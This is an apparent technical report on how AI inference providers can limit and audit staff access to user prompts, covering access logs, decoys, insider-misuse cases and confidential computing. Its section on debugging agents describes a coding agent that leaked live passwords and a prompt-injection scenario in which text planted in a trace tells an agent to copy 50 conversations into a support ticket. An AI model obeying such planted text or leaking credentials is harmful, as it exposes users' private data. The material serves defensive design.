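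The main inconvenience is that engineers can't search encrypted text, for example to find every conversation that mentions insulin pumps. To open a record, the on-call engineer needs its request ID, which she can get from a complaint or from the metadata. This slows down some investigations, but it also stops a curious engineer from browsing. An intruder who controls the approval system could still issue himself permits, so the key service should enforce its own limit on the number of records it unlocks.

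### Analysing dumps in a closed environment

A memory dump mixes many customers' data in one file, so per-record keys don't help, and the operator has to control where the file goes and what comes out of it. A closed analysis environment is meant to prevent the kind of leak that Microsoft suspects led to the Storm-0558 theft.

The crashed server writes the dump straight to encrypted storage that only a few analysis machines can read. Those machines already have the debugger, the source code and the files that match memory addresses to function names. They can receive updates but can't open connections to the outside. The engineer works on them through a remote display and writes up what she finds. A second person reads her write-up before it leaves the machines. The system deletes the dump on a set date.

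Findings should go on a fixed form, because a reviewer can check a function name, a line number and a list of tensor dimensions in seconds. Free text and screenshots take longer to check, and sensitive data in them is easier to miss. Even a stack trace can contain a prompt, since GDB normally prints each function's argument values, so the export should leave those values out.

A script can fill in most of the form before anyone opens the dump. If the function name and dimensions are enough to explain the crash, as they were in the vLLM bug described earlier, nobody needs to look at the rest of the dump.

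Working this way is slower because the engineer can't use her own tools, paste an error into a search engine or ask an outside AI assistant about it, though an AI provider can run one of its own models inside the environment. For an ordinary crash the delay hardly matters, because the operator can restart the server and examine the dump the next day.

### Controlling where data can go

Once an engineer has text on her screen, she or malware on her computer may try to copy it elsewhere. Operators restrict the computer and the network to prevent this.

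The computer can be a locked-down workstation like the ones Microsoft requires for abuse review, or a remote desktop that sends her only a picture of the screen. The operator turns off the shared clipboard, file transfer, printing and USB storage. It also blocks uploads from the browser so she can't attach a file to a personal email.

The safest network rule is to block all outgoing connections except those to listed destinations. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes this rule for the company's research systems. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had taken a similar approach to internet connections in its internal systems and had physically isolated some infrastructure from outside networks. A server that has to answer customers over the internet can't be completely isolated.

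If a list of allowed destinations includes a cloud-storage service, a thief can upload prompts to his own account there, because it has the same web address as the operator's account. The operator therefore also needs a rule about which accounts may receive data. Filters that scan outgoing text for member numbers are easier to defeat, since compressing or encrypting a file hides the numbers.

#### What AI developers report

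Anthropic has published the most detailed list of such controls, but it wrote the list to protect model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary", experimental limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It says that Anthropic may eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on employees' computers.

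Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls. One stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Another makes privileged accounts sign in again every hour. A third rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the caller has valid credentials. A similar rule on Together AI's repository would probably have stopped the outsider who used a leaked credential to download customers' prompts.

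According to the blogger's commentary, the August 2026 report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have exceptions.

In its reports, Anthropic also places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of these protections, and its definition covers anyone who can request time-limited access to systems that process the weights. That includes the person who matters most here, an on-call engineer with break-glass access to an inference server. The controls may still make theft harder for that engineer, but Anthropic doesn't say that they would prevent it.

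RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels for model weights (RAND, 2024). Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders, and allows staff to use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. Level 4 is meant to withstand leading state-backed groups, and adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At level 5, which RAND considered unachievable at the time, staff would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users. They could not connect an outside device to that network even to debug a critical production fault, so the operator would give up some emergency access for security.

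Some of the experts thought rate limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right depends partly on what the operator is trying to protect.

### Why bandwidth limits protect weights better than prompts

A bandwidth limit works by making theft slow enough to notice. The time a transfer takes is:

seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

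At a limit of 10 megabits a second, the results are:

| Data | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | About nine days |
| One GPU's KV cache | 50 GB | About 11 hours |
| 100,000 prompts of 8 KB each | 800 MB | About 11 minutes |
| The insurer's 900 prompts from a 15-minute capture | 7.2 MB | About 6 seconds |
| One prompt | 8 KB | Less than a hundredth of a second |

A security team has a fair chance of spotting a transfer that takes nine days, and the weights that Anthropic describes are several times larger than a terabyte. Copying the prompts takes eleven minutes, which fits inside a single approved session, and a thief who compressed them first would probably need less than half that time.

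To make stealing 100,000 prompts take nine days as well, the operator would have to lower the limit to about 8 kilobits a second. That is too slow for an inference server, which has to send answers to users all day, and even a remote desktop needs far more. The operator could set a much lower limit for the engineer's session than for the server's public traffic, but even at 8 kilobits a second, copying one prompt would take only eight seconds.

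Limiting the number of records a session can read protects prompts better than limiting the number of bytes it can transfer. With a limit of 20 prompts an hour, stealing 100,000 prompts would take months at any network speed, while an engineer who reads each prompt would hardly be affected. Bandwidth limits are still useful on inference servers because they protect the weights and slow the copying of a full GPU dump, but an operator shouldn't cite them as its protection for prompts.

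### Screens, photographs and memory

Network filters can't stop an engineer from photographing her screen. A full screen holds perhaps 4,000 characters, so an 8 KB prompt takes two photographs and the insurer's 900 prompts take 1,800, which is tedious enough to discourage bulk theft by hand.

A script could copy the prompts much faster. The largest standard QR code holds almost 3 KB. If an engineer can run her own program, it could display ten codes a second while her phone films them, and copying the 100,000 prompts would take about seven and a half hours. The network would carry only ordinary remote-desktop traffic. This is another reason to give her typed commands such as `show_request`, which can't draw QR codes.

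At level 4, RAND would ban devices near the equipment that holds the weights, and at level 5 it would supervise everyone with physical access. These rules suit a guarded room but not an engineer on call at home with her phone beside her. The provider could let her read a trace or one masked request from home, and require her to come into a supervised room to use a debugger or read a dump. It can also display her name and the time faintly across the screen, so that a leaked photograph identifies her. This watermark may deter her, but she could still retype the text.

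Device rules also can't make an engineer forget what she has read. RAND's report on weights notes that she can leave with a model's architecture memorized. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about techniques that AI companies want to keep secret. It warns that these ideas can leak through conversations and visible screens, and that employees who accidentally reveal something in casual talk are a major risk that technical controls alone can't address. Its main remedy is to divide the information so that fewer people know all of it.

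Prompts are even easier to remember than techniques. An engineer who reads "Priya Nair has diabetes" could repeat it at dinner without meaning any harm. The operator can reduce this risk by having the proxy mask the member's name and number, so that the engineer can read why the assistant refused the pump without learning who asked for it.

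## Auditing access and catching insider misuse

An engineer with all the required approvals can still read a conversation she has no work reason to open. A proxy that lets her open 20 prompts an hour during a real incident won't detect that one of them came from her ex-partner. To catch this kind of misuse, the operator needs a record of what she opened and someone to check it.

### Documented cases

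In July 2010 Google dismissed a site reliability engineer, whose job required broad access, for going through users' private accounts. Gawker broke the story that September, reporting that he had spied on at least four teenagers he knew from a technology group and had looked up one boy's call logs. Google acted after someone reported him, and then promised to spend much more time auditing its logs. A rule requiring a support case for each account an engineer accesses would have helped most, because no real case would have led him to those teenagers.

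In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up contact details behind accounts that criticised the Saudi royal family, in return for a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Prosecutors also charged a site reliability engineer, who they say looked up more than 6,000 accounts over about six months in 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia before anyone could arrest him. The alleged total averages roughly 33 accounts a day, so a limit of 20 an hour would not have stopped him. Checking each lookup against his work probably would have, since keeping the site running gave him no reason to look up dissidents' phone numbers.

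Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support staff outside the United States to copy customers' data. The theft affected 69,461 people. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom, fired the staff involved, and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. In December 2025, police in Hyderabad arrested a former support agent. Unlike the engineers at Google and Twitter, support agents open customers' accounts all day, so their misuse is hard to distinguish from their normal work. A useful control would have unlocked an account only while that customer had an open case, and compared the number of accounts each agent opened with the number of cases they handled.

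The recent cases at AI companies involve other internal tools, not debuggers. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. It alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in the company's executive conference room, though the charge is unproven. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he had also used a staff AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*, adds that he used a productivity tool to learn about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed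 or taken customer data, source code or model weights.

Like a tracing dashboard, an AI search tool for staff gives many employees quick answers from whatever the company has stored. The engineer's queries were discovered only after colleagues had found the recorder. A tool that checked whether a document was relevant to his job could have refused his queries, or at least alerted someone while he was still making them. AsiaOne also reports that the size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred intruders, but that AI agents can now sift through it. A large, messy trace store may once have deterred intruders in the same way, and AI agents can now sift through that too.

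Access that outlives its purpose can also get an employee into trouble. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to one of them, the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons but says it found a pattern of misconduct by all three. Whoever is right, an expiry date would have ended the access without IT's help, and a good access record would make the dispute much easier to settle.

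### What an access record must contain

The on-call engineer who reads one of the insurer's garbled answers at 2 a.m. might leave this record:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person and device | Engineer 212, on laptop 2291 | Was she on call, and using her own machine? |
| Approver | Engineer 087 | Could he approve this, and does he approve most of her requests? |
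| Reason | Incident 4127 | Was the incident open, and about this customer? |
| Approved scope | One request from the insurer, for 30 minutes | Did she stay within it? |
| Command | `show_request`, with the fields she asked for | Did she need those fields? |
| Records read | Request 81f3 | Whose conversation was it? |
| Output size | 1 record, 3.9 KB | Did the command return more than it should have? |
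| Time | 02:14 to 02:21 | Did she go on reading after the repair? |

Many logs omit the exact records accessed and the size of the output. If a log doesn't identify the records, the insurer can't tell which member's conversation the engineer opened. The output size shows when a command that looks narrow returns too much data, such as the 7.2 MB of a full 15-minute capture instead of the expected 3.9 KB.

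The record should also show whether a person or a program acted. Google Cloud separates human events, service events and service impersonation in its logs so that investigators can review the human events first. Without that separation, it would be hard to find an engineer who read three traces among the entries from a nightly backup that reads all of them.

The "records read" field is hard to fill in for debuggers and memory dumps, because nobody can list what an engineer noticed in a file that holds dozens of conversations. The operator can instead record the dump's ID and size, every copy and its deletion date, and the IDs of the requests in the batch. If the dump leaks, the operator can use the request IDs to find out whose prompts it might have contained.

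The access log should not include the text the engineer saw. Operators keep these logs for years and show them to security staff, auditors and sometimes customers, so including the text would create another copy of the conversation where more people could read it. Some workplace AI tools do copy the text. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Microsoft's compliance product, Purview, stores employees' Copilot prompts and the answers in a hidden folder in their mailboxes for compliance staff to search. That suits an employer that wants to search conversations, but an operator auditing its engineers needs to know only which conversations they opened.

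Text can also get into the record by accident. If the engineer can search for a phrase, her command might contain "Priya Nair diabetes", and a free-text reason might name the illness. Restricting commands to IDs and reasons to incident numbers prevents both. A plain hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the prompt is also unsafe, because a curious auditor could hash likely questions and look for a match.

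Some sessions need a full recording, particularly those in which an engineer had shell access. The operator should encrypt the recording, store it apart from the log, and give it the same access and deletion rules as the prompts it shows. The log then needs only the recording's ID.

### Making tampering visible

An insider who can edit the log can erase the evidence. Hash chaining makes such edits visible by calculating a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

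hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. A toy version shows how the chain works. Suppose H multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the number of records read, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 17, and the log has three entries. The engineer responsible for the second entry read 900 records and later changes the entry to 1:

| Entry | Records read | Calculation | Original value | Value after the change |
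|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17 × 31 + 1 = 528 | 528 | 528 |
| 2 | 900 | 528 × 31 + 900 = 17,268 | 268 | 369 |
| 3 | 2 | 268 × 31 + 2 = 8,310 | 310 | 441 |

If she edits only the entry, its stored value of 268 no longer matches its contents. If she also recalculates the values from that entry on, the chain looks consistent but ends in 441 instead of 310, and anyone who wrote down the original final value will notice.

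The toy function is far too weak for real use, because an entry of 1,900 records would also produce 268. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit outputs. Nobody has published a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output.

The chain protects nothing unless someone outside the engineer's reach holds a recent value. The operator can send the latest value to its customers or an outside company every ten minutes. An intruder could then rewrite only the last ten minutes of records without detection.

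Hashing also can't reveal that the system failed to write an entry. Someone who administers both the inference servers and the log can switch off logging, read the prompts and switch it on again, and the hash chain will still be intact. A separate team should therefore run the log under a separate account. The proxy should have permission to add entries but not to change or delete them, and it should wait for the log to confirm an entry before it shows the engineer any text. The log's administrators should have no access to prompts, so that hiding a theft would require someone from each team.

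This conflicts with Czapiński and Wolafka's advice to let a proxy keep its logs locally when the log service is down. During the outage, the proxy's own administrators control the evidence. That risk is reasonable for a command that restarts a server, but it is better to refuse a command that shows a prompt, or to require the offline emergency credential.

If the log contains no prompts, 10,000 sessions a year at 10 KB each take up about 100 MB, so the operator can easily keep the records for the several years that Microsoft would have needed in the Storm-0558 investigation.

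### Comparing the reason with the queries

Software can check every session against the incident the engineer cited. It can confirm that the incident was open, that the records belonged to the affected customer, that the engineer was on call, and that she stopped when the incident closed. If a session fails any of these checks, a person should review it the same day.

A session can pass all of these checks and still be improper. Incident 4127 concerns garbled answers from the insurer's assistant. If the engineer opened one garbled answer and then eleven readable ones, all from the same member, every record belonged to the right customer but eleven had nothing to do with the fault. A reviewer who knows how engineers debug would ask about those eleven. The log can't show whether the answers were readable, so the reviewer may have to open one or two under a separate approval.

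Google Cloud says its systems check log entries in real time against signs of known threats and alert its security team when they find a match. Investigators from outside engineering and operations then establish whether the access was deliberate, accidental, caused by a bug, or made by someone using stolen credentials. This is sensible because the engineer named in the log may have had their credentials stolen.

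#### Decoy records

A decoy is an invented record that nobody has a reason to open, so opening one is suspicious. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the Dragos team could trace each fake secret to a single provider because it put each one into a single prompt and never used it again. An insurer could similarly put a different invented member in the trace store, the backup and the tracing vendor's copy.

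How well decoys work depends on how much the insider reads. If one record in 1,000 is a decoy and someone opens *n* records at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Decoy records are useful for detecting bulk theft but rarely catch an engineer who looks up someone she knows. If one record in a thousand is a decoy, a thief who copies 900 records has a 59 per cent chance of copying at least one decoy, and a thief who copies 10,000 is almost certain to. An engineer who looks up one ex-partner has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of opening a decoy, and in practice no chance, because she searches for a name she knows.

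Backups and indexing jobs also read decoys. If the operator ignores all alarms from service accounts, a thief can copy the data through one of those accounts. The alarm should exclude only scheduled jobs that run at their usual time and send data to their usual destination.

#### Telling the customer

The customer often knows whether it reported a fault when no reviewer at the provider does. If an entry shows that someone opened one of the insurer's requests for incident 4127, the insurer's engineer will understand why, since she called about it that night, but an entry for an incident she has never heard of won't make sense to her. Google sends customers such entries through Access Transparency, a log of its staff's access to their data.

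A notice doesn't delay access as customer approval does, so the provider can send one even after a genuine emergency override. It is also one of the few checks that still work when several people at the provider are colluding, provided they can't suppress it. But the insurer has to read its notices. It could automatically compare them with its own support tickets, so that a person would review only the unexplained ones.

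### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a provider has 10,000 access sessions a year, of which five are misuse. It buys a detector that catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate sessions:

| | Sessions | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Legitimate | 9,995 | 2% | 199.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 204.4 |

The detector raises about 204 alarms, of which 4 or 5 are real. An engineer whose session triggers an alarm is therefore innocent about 98 per cent of the time, even though the detector sounds very accurate. Legitimate sessions outnumber misuse by 2,000 to one, so the detector's small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

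The detector is still worth having. If the security team reviewed 204 random sessions a year instead of the 204 flagged ones, it would expect to find 0.1 cases of misuse, so the alarms improve its chances more than fortyfold. Reviewing them takes about 100 hours a year, at half an hour each. The bigger danger is that reviewers will become less attentive, as approvers do, because about 44 false alarms come with each real one.

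Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the catch rate. If the detector flagged only 0.1 per cent of legitimate sessions, it would raise about 14 alarms, and nearly a third would be real. If it caught every case of misuse but still flagged 2 per cent of legitimate sessions, it would still raise 200 false alarms and would catch an average of only half a case more.

A provider cannot measure these rates from five real cases a year, some of which it will never discover. It can instead have trusted staff carry out improper sessions on invented data and count how many the detector flags, though staff who actually misuse access may behave differently.

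Break-glass sessions don't need a detector because one person can read them all. If a provider's engineers use the override 30 times a quarter, reading the year's 120 sessions takes 60 hours, at half an hour each. Reading all 10,000 sessions would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three people working full-time, and few companies would pay for that. This is a strong reason to keep the override rare, since nobody will read every session once engineers use it routinely.

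Some routine access happens on an even larger scale. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI pays outside workers to read users' chats. A proposed class action, described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, puts the number of conversations in the millions. Checking each reading by hand would take about as many people as the reading itself, so the protection has to come before workers read the conversations, from removing names and assigning conversations to workers instead of letting them search.

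An AI model could read every routine session, and it might raise fewer false alarms than older detectors. Because misuse is rare, many of its alarms could still be false, so a person should decide what happens after each one. The operator should also run the model on its own machines, because the evidence may contain prompts and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after an intrusion, the company did its forensic analysis on its own infrastructure with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The attacker's data and the credentials it referred to stayed on the company's systems.

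### Collusion, friendship and staff privacy

Two colluding employees can defeat multi-party authorisation, since one can request access and the other approve it. The log will contain many approvals by the same person for the same requester, but that is normal in a team of four. Assigning approvers at random makes collusion harder. With 20 eligible approvers and one accomplice, a request has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the accomplice. The requester could keep withdrawing and refiling the request until it does, so the log has to include withdrawn and refused requests as well as approved ones.

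Barrett and colleagues suggest that teammates review one another's overrides, but teammates are the people least likely to report a friend. The team's weekly meeting is a good place to identify missing tools, while someone in another department or outside the company should check for misuse. Hiding the engineer's name from that reviewer helps in a large company, but in a small one the reviewer can still identify her from the time of the session and the on-call schedule.

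Auditing also means watching staff, and an access log shows when an engineer works, how fast, and on what. With 200 false alarms a year, most of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. The operator can limit the log to production sessions, keep managers from using it to measure performance, and start each inquiry by asking the engineer what happened instead of suspending her. Searches of the log need a case number and must be logged themselves, or a reviewer could use them to track a colleague. Illingworth notes that no employer has yet been shown to have disciplined someone over what they typed into a company AI tool, but employees can reasonably worry about it. People who distrust the audit will look for ways around the proxy.

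A good log also helps engineers. If a member's letter leaks, the log can show that the engineer on call that night never opened it.

### AI agents that debug production

An AI agent that investigates faults at night needs the same audit as an engineer, plus some stricter rules, because it can misuse a credential without anyone intending harm. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine review, so it collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. It had read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. A warning given to an agent in one session may be missing from the next, whereas an engineer would probably remember it.

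#### Separate identities

If an agent uses the on-call engineer's account to read 400 traces while she is asleep, the log will show that she read them. Investigators could blame her for the agent's actions, and she could hide her own misuse by attributing it to the agent. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and the log should also record which person or alert started it.

An access log may not show whether an agent misused a customer's data. Suppose one agent investigates an insurer's garbled answers and a recipe company's crash on the same night. The log shows that it read a trace from each customer and then posted a summary to the recipe company's ticket. If the agent read the insurer's trace while working on the recipe company's crash, it misused the insurer's data and may have put some of it in the summary. If it read the trace while working on the insurer's incident, it did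 nothing wrong. The log entries are the same in both cases.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that if no log field records which task an action belonged to, at least two different assignments of actions to tasks fit the same logs, and no later analysis can determine which is correct. Trace IDs don't solve this, because one task can produce many traces and one trace can include work for several tasks. Session IDs fail when the agent retries a step in a new session or starts sub-agents.

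They propose attaching a delegation ID to each action as it happens, to identify the grant of authority the agent is acting under. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the record links the new delegation to the old one, so an investigator can retrieve everything that followed from incident 4127. Each entry also names the agent, the resource and one of four basic actions (read, write, share or invoke). None of these fields requires the text of a prompt. Both authors work for Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells log-analysis software, but the proof doesn't depend on any product. The method shows what the agent did and under whose authority, but not whether a mistake or a hostile instruction caused it.

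#### No credentials of its own

An agent should never hold break-glass credentials. The override exists for situations that the rules didn't foresee, which call for someone who can answer for the decision the next day. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, go further and give agents no lasting production credentials at all. Suppose the agent wants to restart a server:

1. The agent proposes the restart, naming the server and the exact parameters.
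2. A separate service checks the proposal against policy and signs a certificate. The certificate is valid for one use within a short period.
3. The broker, a program that stands between the agent and the servers, checks that the agent's request matches the certificate and that nobody has revoked it.
4. The broker compares the server's current state with its state at the time of approval, and refuses if it has changed too much.
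5. The broker creates a short-lived credential for this one action, carries out the restart itself, and signs a record of the result.

The fourth step could matter a lot in debugging. If an engineer has attached a debugger to the server since the restart was approved, restarting would destroy her evidence. The broker could refuse the restart, provided its description of the server includes debuggers. The broker also signs a record of every refusal, so a reviewer can see what the agent tried to do. If the broker can't reach the service that lists revoked certificates, it blocks the request.

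Emergency identities for people stay outside this system and have their own sign-in, approval and audit. When the broker is down, the agent can do nothing, so a person has to take over.

He and Yu's design controls changes to production but not reads of data such as prompts, which is an important gap for an operator worried about privacy. An agent could obey every rule about restarts and still read every trace in the store. To close the gap, the operator would have to send read commands through the broker as well, with certificates that name the request IDs. The protection also disappears if any server accepts commands from a source other than the broker.

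#### Traces that contain instructions

All the content in a captured trace comes from other sources, including people who may be hostile. An attacker posing as a member could ask the insurer's assistant about a pump and add a paragraph addressed to whatever software reads the trace later. The attacker might describe the wrong answer as a known bug and claim that the fix is to attach the last 50 conversations to the customer's support ticket. The assistant ignores the paragraph, but the attacker then clicks thumbs-down, and the complaint sends the debugging agent to that trace.

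An engineer would find the paragraph odd, but the agent receives it in the same stream of text as its real instructions and may follow it. Because the agent can read the conversations and write to tickets, it could copy conversations into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. Telling the agent to treat traces as data makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

A safer design divides the work so that no single agent can both read untrusted text and send data out. One agent reads the trace and has no other tools. It fills in a fixed form with the type of fault, the document version and the name of the tool that failed. Another agent, which never sees the trace, uses the form to propose a repair. The hostile paragraph could still make the first agent report the wrong fault, but the form is too small to hold 50 conversations.

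Agents should also start from metadata, as engineers do. When an agent has to open a full trace, a person should approve it. Another agent should not count as the second approver, because text that fooled the first agent might well fool the second.

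## Systems that give operators no way in

Under every control described so far, someone can still read a prompt, whether an engineer with an approval or the person who opens the safe in a lockout. Apple decided that nobody should be able to read prompts on the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 announcement of the system, says that companies may design the access controls on break-glass interfaces well, but that it is "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits" on those interfaces while someone is using them. An administrator who backs up a failing server during an outage might accidentally copy users' data. Ransomware gangs also try to steal administrators' credentials so they can use these interfaces.

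Apple's argument holds for shells and debuggers, because a closed analysis environment controls where a memory dump goes but still lets the engineer inside read all of it. The argument is weaker against typed commands, where limits can be enforced while the engineer is working. The provider's `show_request` command returns one named record, the proxy stops at 20 prompts an hour, and the key service unlocks only what the permit lists.

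However, the provider enforces these limits on itself. Google keeps offline SSH keys for lockouts, and Microsoft alone decides when an emergency lets it skip a customer's approval. The insurer can't tell from outside whether someone has raised the limit of 20 prompts an hour. Even in a tightly limited session, an engineer reads someone's medical question. A company that mainly worries about careless or curious staff can probably manage with safe proxies. Apple's design is for users who would rather not rely on the operator's restraint.

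### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

1. Apple signs a release of the server software and publishes its measurement, a hash of the code, in a public log. Apple can add to this log but can't remove an entry without detection.
2. A server, which Apple calls a node, starts up. Its security chip, the Secure Enclave, lets it run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code while it is running.
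3. A user's phone asks for nodes. A load balancer that doesn't know who is asking returns a small set of them, each with an attestation. The phone rejects any node whose measurement isn't in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those nodes can read it, then sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.
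6. When the node restarts, the Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the disk that holds working data and discards the old ones. Anything left on that disk becomes unreadable.

Apple's nodes have no remote shell, debugger, developer mode or general-purpose logging system. Engineers get only logs and metrics whose fields Apple specified and audited beforehand. Apple also periodically recycles the memory that handles users' data, in case fragments of old requests remain there.

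The small set of nodes in step 3 limits what an intruder can do. If there were 5,000 nodes and each phone encrypted its request for 50 of them, an intruder who took over one node could decrypt about 1 per cent of requests and couldn't choose whose requests they were.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's phones and computers and confirmed that it uses this protocol. They also found that the device sends simple tasks such as summarising an email to Private Cloud Compute without telling the user, and that no setting keeps such tasks on the device. Many people therefore depend on these guarantees without knowing it.

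### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple began running its most demanding requests, including those in which an agent uses tools, on Google's machines. These have NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. They use confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts and isolates a virtual machine's memory so that the host software can't read it. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out that in an ordinary cloud, the provider can read a customer's virtual machines without restriction.

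Apple kept the same requirements for Google's data centres, including the ban on privileged access, but had to meet them differently. In its own data centres, Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch. In Google's, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the hardware in the fleet. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation has to rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen signing key isn't enough to fake it. A separate virtual machine with no outside inputs holds the decryption keys.

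Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software, from the firmware up. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, describes an open-source host system that the two companies built for this purpose. Apple alone approves the software that its devices will trust.

Apple said the system was "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over a summer preview, so the earliest requests had fewer of them.

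Apple promised to cover Google Cloud in an update to its security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, dates one expansion of the guide to 7 July in its *Change record* (2026). The new contents list includes "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities" but no chapter on Google Cloud. It also includes an agent that keeps a limited amount of information between requests, so some parts of the system are no longer strictly stateless. The guide still ruled out privileged interfaces for Apple's engineers when ConductAtlas last captured it, on 21 October.

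### How attestation reveals a debug mode

Confidential hardware has debug modes because developers need them. An operator could use one as a hidden way in, so the manufacturers make the mode visible in the attestation:

| Hardware | What debug mode allows | How a client can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The host can read and change the virtual machine's memory | A debug bit in the machine's attributes |
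| AMD SEV-SNP | The host can have the machine's memory decrypted | A debug bit in the machine's policy |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The parent machine can read the enclave's console | Measurements made up entirely of zeros |
| NVIDIA GPUs in developer-tools mode | Profilers work, with security protections off | The GPU's reported mode and debug status |

The operator chooses whether to use debug mode when it starts the virtual machine or resets the GPU, and has to repeat that step to change the mode. An engineer can't switch a live server to debug mode and read the prompts already in its memory, because restarting would clear them. Clients that check the attestation would then see that the server was in debug mode and send no new prompts. The engineer can still debug a separate machine with made-up prompts.

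All this depends on the client checking the right field. On Intel and AMD hardware, the debug bit is separate from the software measurement, so a client that compares only measurements would accept a server in debug mode. Amazon's approach is safer because debug mode replaces the measurement itself with zeros. If the insurer configures its key service to release the retrieval store's key only to an enclave with a particular measurement, an enclave in debug mode won't get the key, even if the insurer doesn't know to check for debug mode.

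The client also can't tell from the debug bit what tools the software contains. An operator could build a remote shell into its server image, leave hardware debugging off and still produce a valid attestation. Someone has to inspect the image to find the shell, which is why Apple publishes its images as well as their measurements.

Attackers can also exploit files that attestation doesn't cover. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security firm Sentry (not the error-monitoring company of the same name), describes a flaw in the program that sets up a Private Cloud Compute node at start-up. An attacker who controlled the node's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and send the node's telemetry to an outside server. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the altered node could look identical to a clean one,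 because attestation covered the installed software but not the writable files that influenced it.

The exposed data was metadata much like that in the insurer's traces, including app identifiers, request IDs, token counts and response times. The researcher worked only on Apple's research copy of the system, and Apple paid him $150,000. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the official record of the flaw, lists it as fixed in release 5E290.3. An outsider was able to find the flaw because Apple publishes its software, which is a good argument for that policy. The flaw also weakens the claim that a phone can verify exactly what a node will do.

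### Google's and Meta's systems

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Pixel phones use it for tasks such as summarising recordings (Google, *Private AI Compute*). According to InfoQ (2025), AMD-based hardware isolates the work on both ordinary processors and TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TPU platform allows no shell access.

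NCC Group, a security consultancy, examined the system between April and September 2025. It found that a relay meant to hide users' addresses could, under certain conditions, leak enough timing information to identify those users. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users creates noise. NCC Group also concluded that the design protects users' data unless Google as a whole organisation decides to expose it, so users must still trust Google.

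Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, lets WhatsApp summarise a user's unread messages. It combines AMD's confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. It prohibits remote shells and exports only approved log lines. NCC Group reviewed the service.

An audit like NCC Group's covers the software as it was during the review. Attestation lets a phone check the software it is about to use and reject a version introduced after the audit. The two work best together, since an auditor can read design documents and question engineers. Apple also hires outside auditors, but for the narrower purpose of reviewing how it provisions its nodes. It lists four reports, for periods ending between July 2025 and April 2026.

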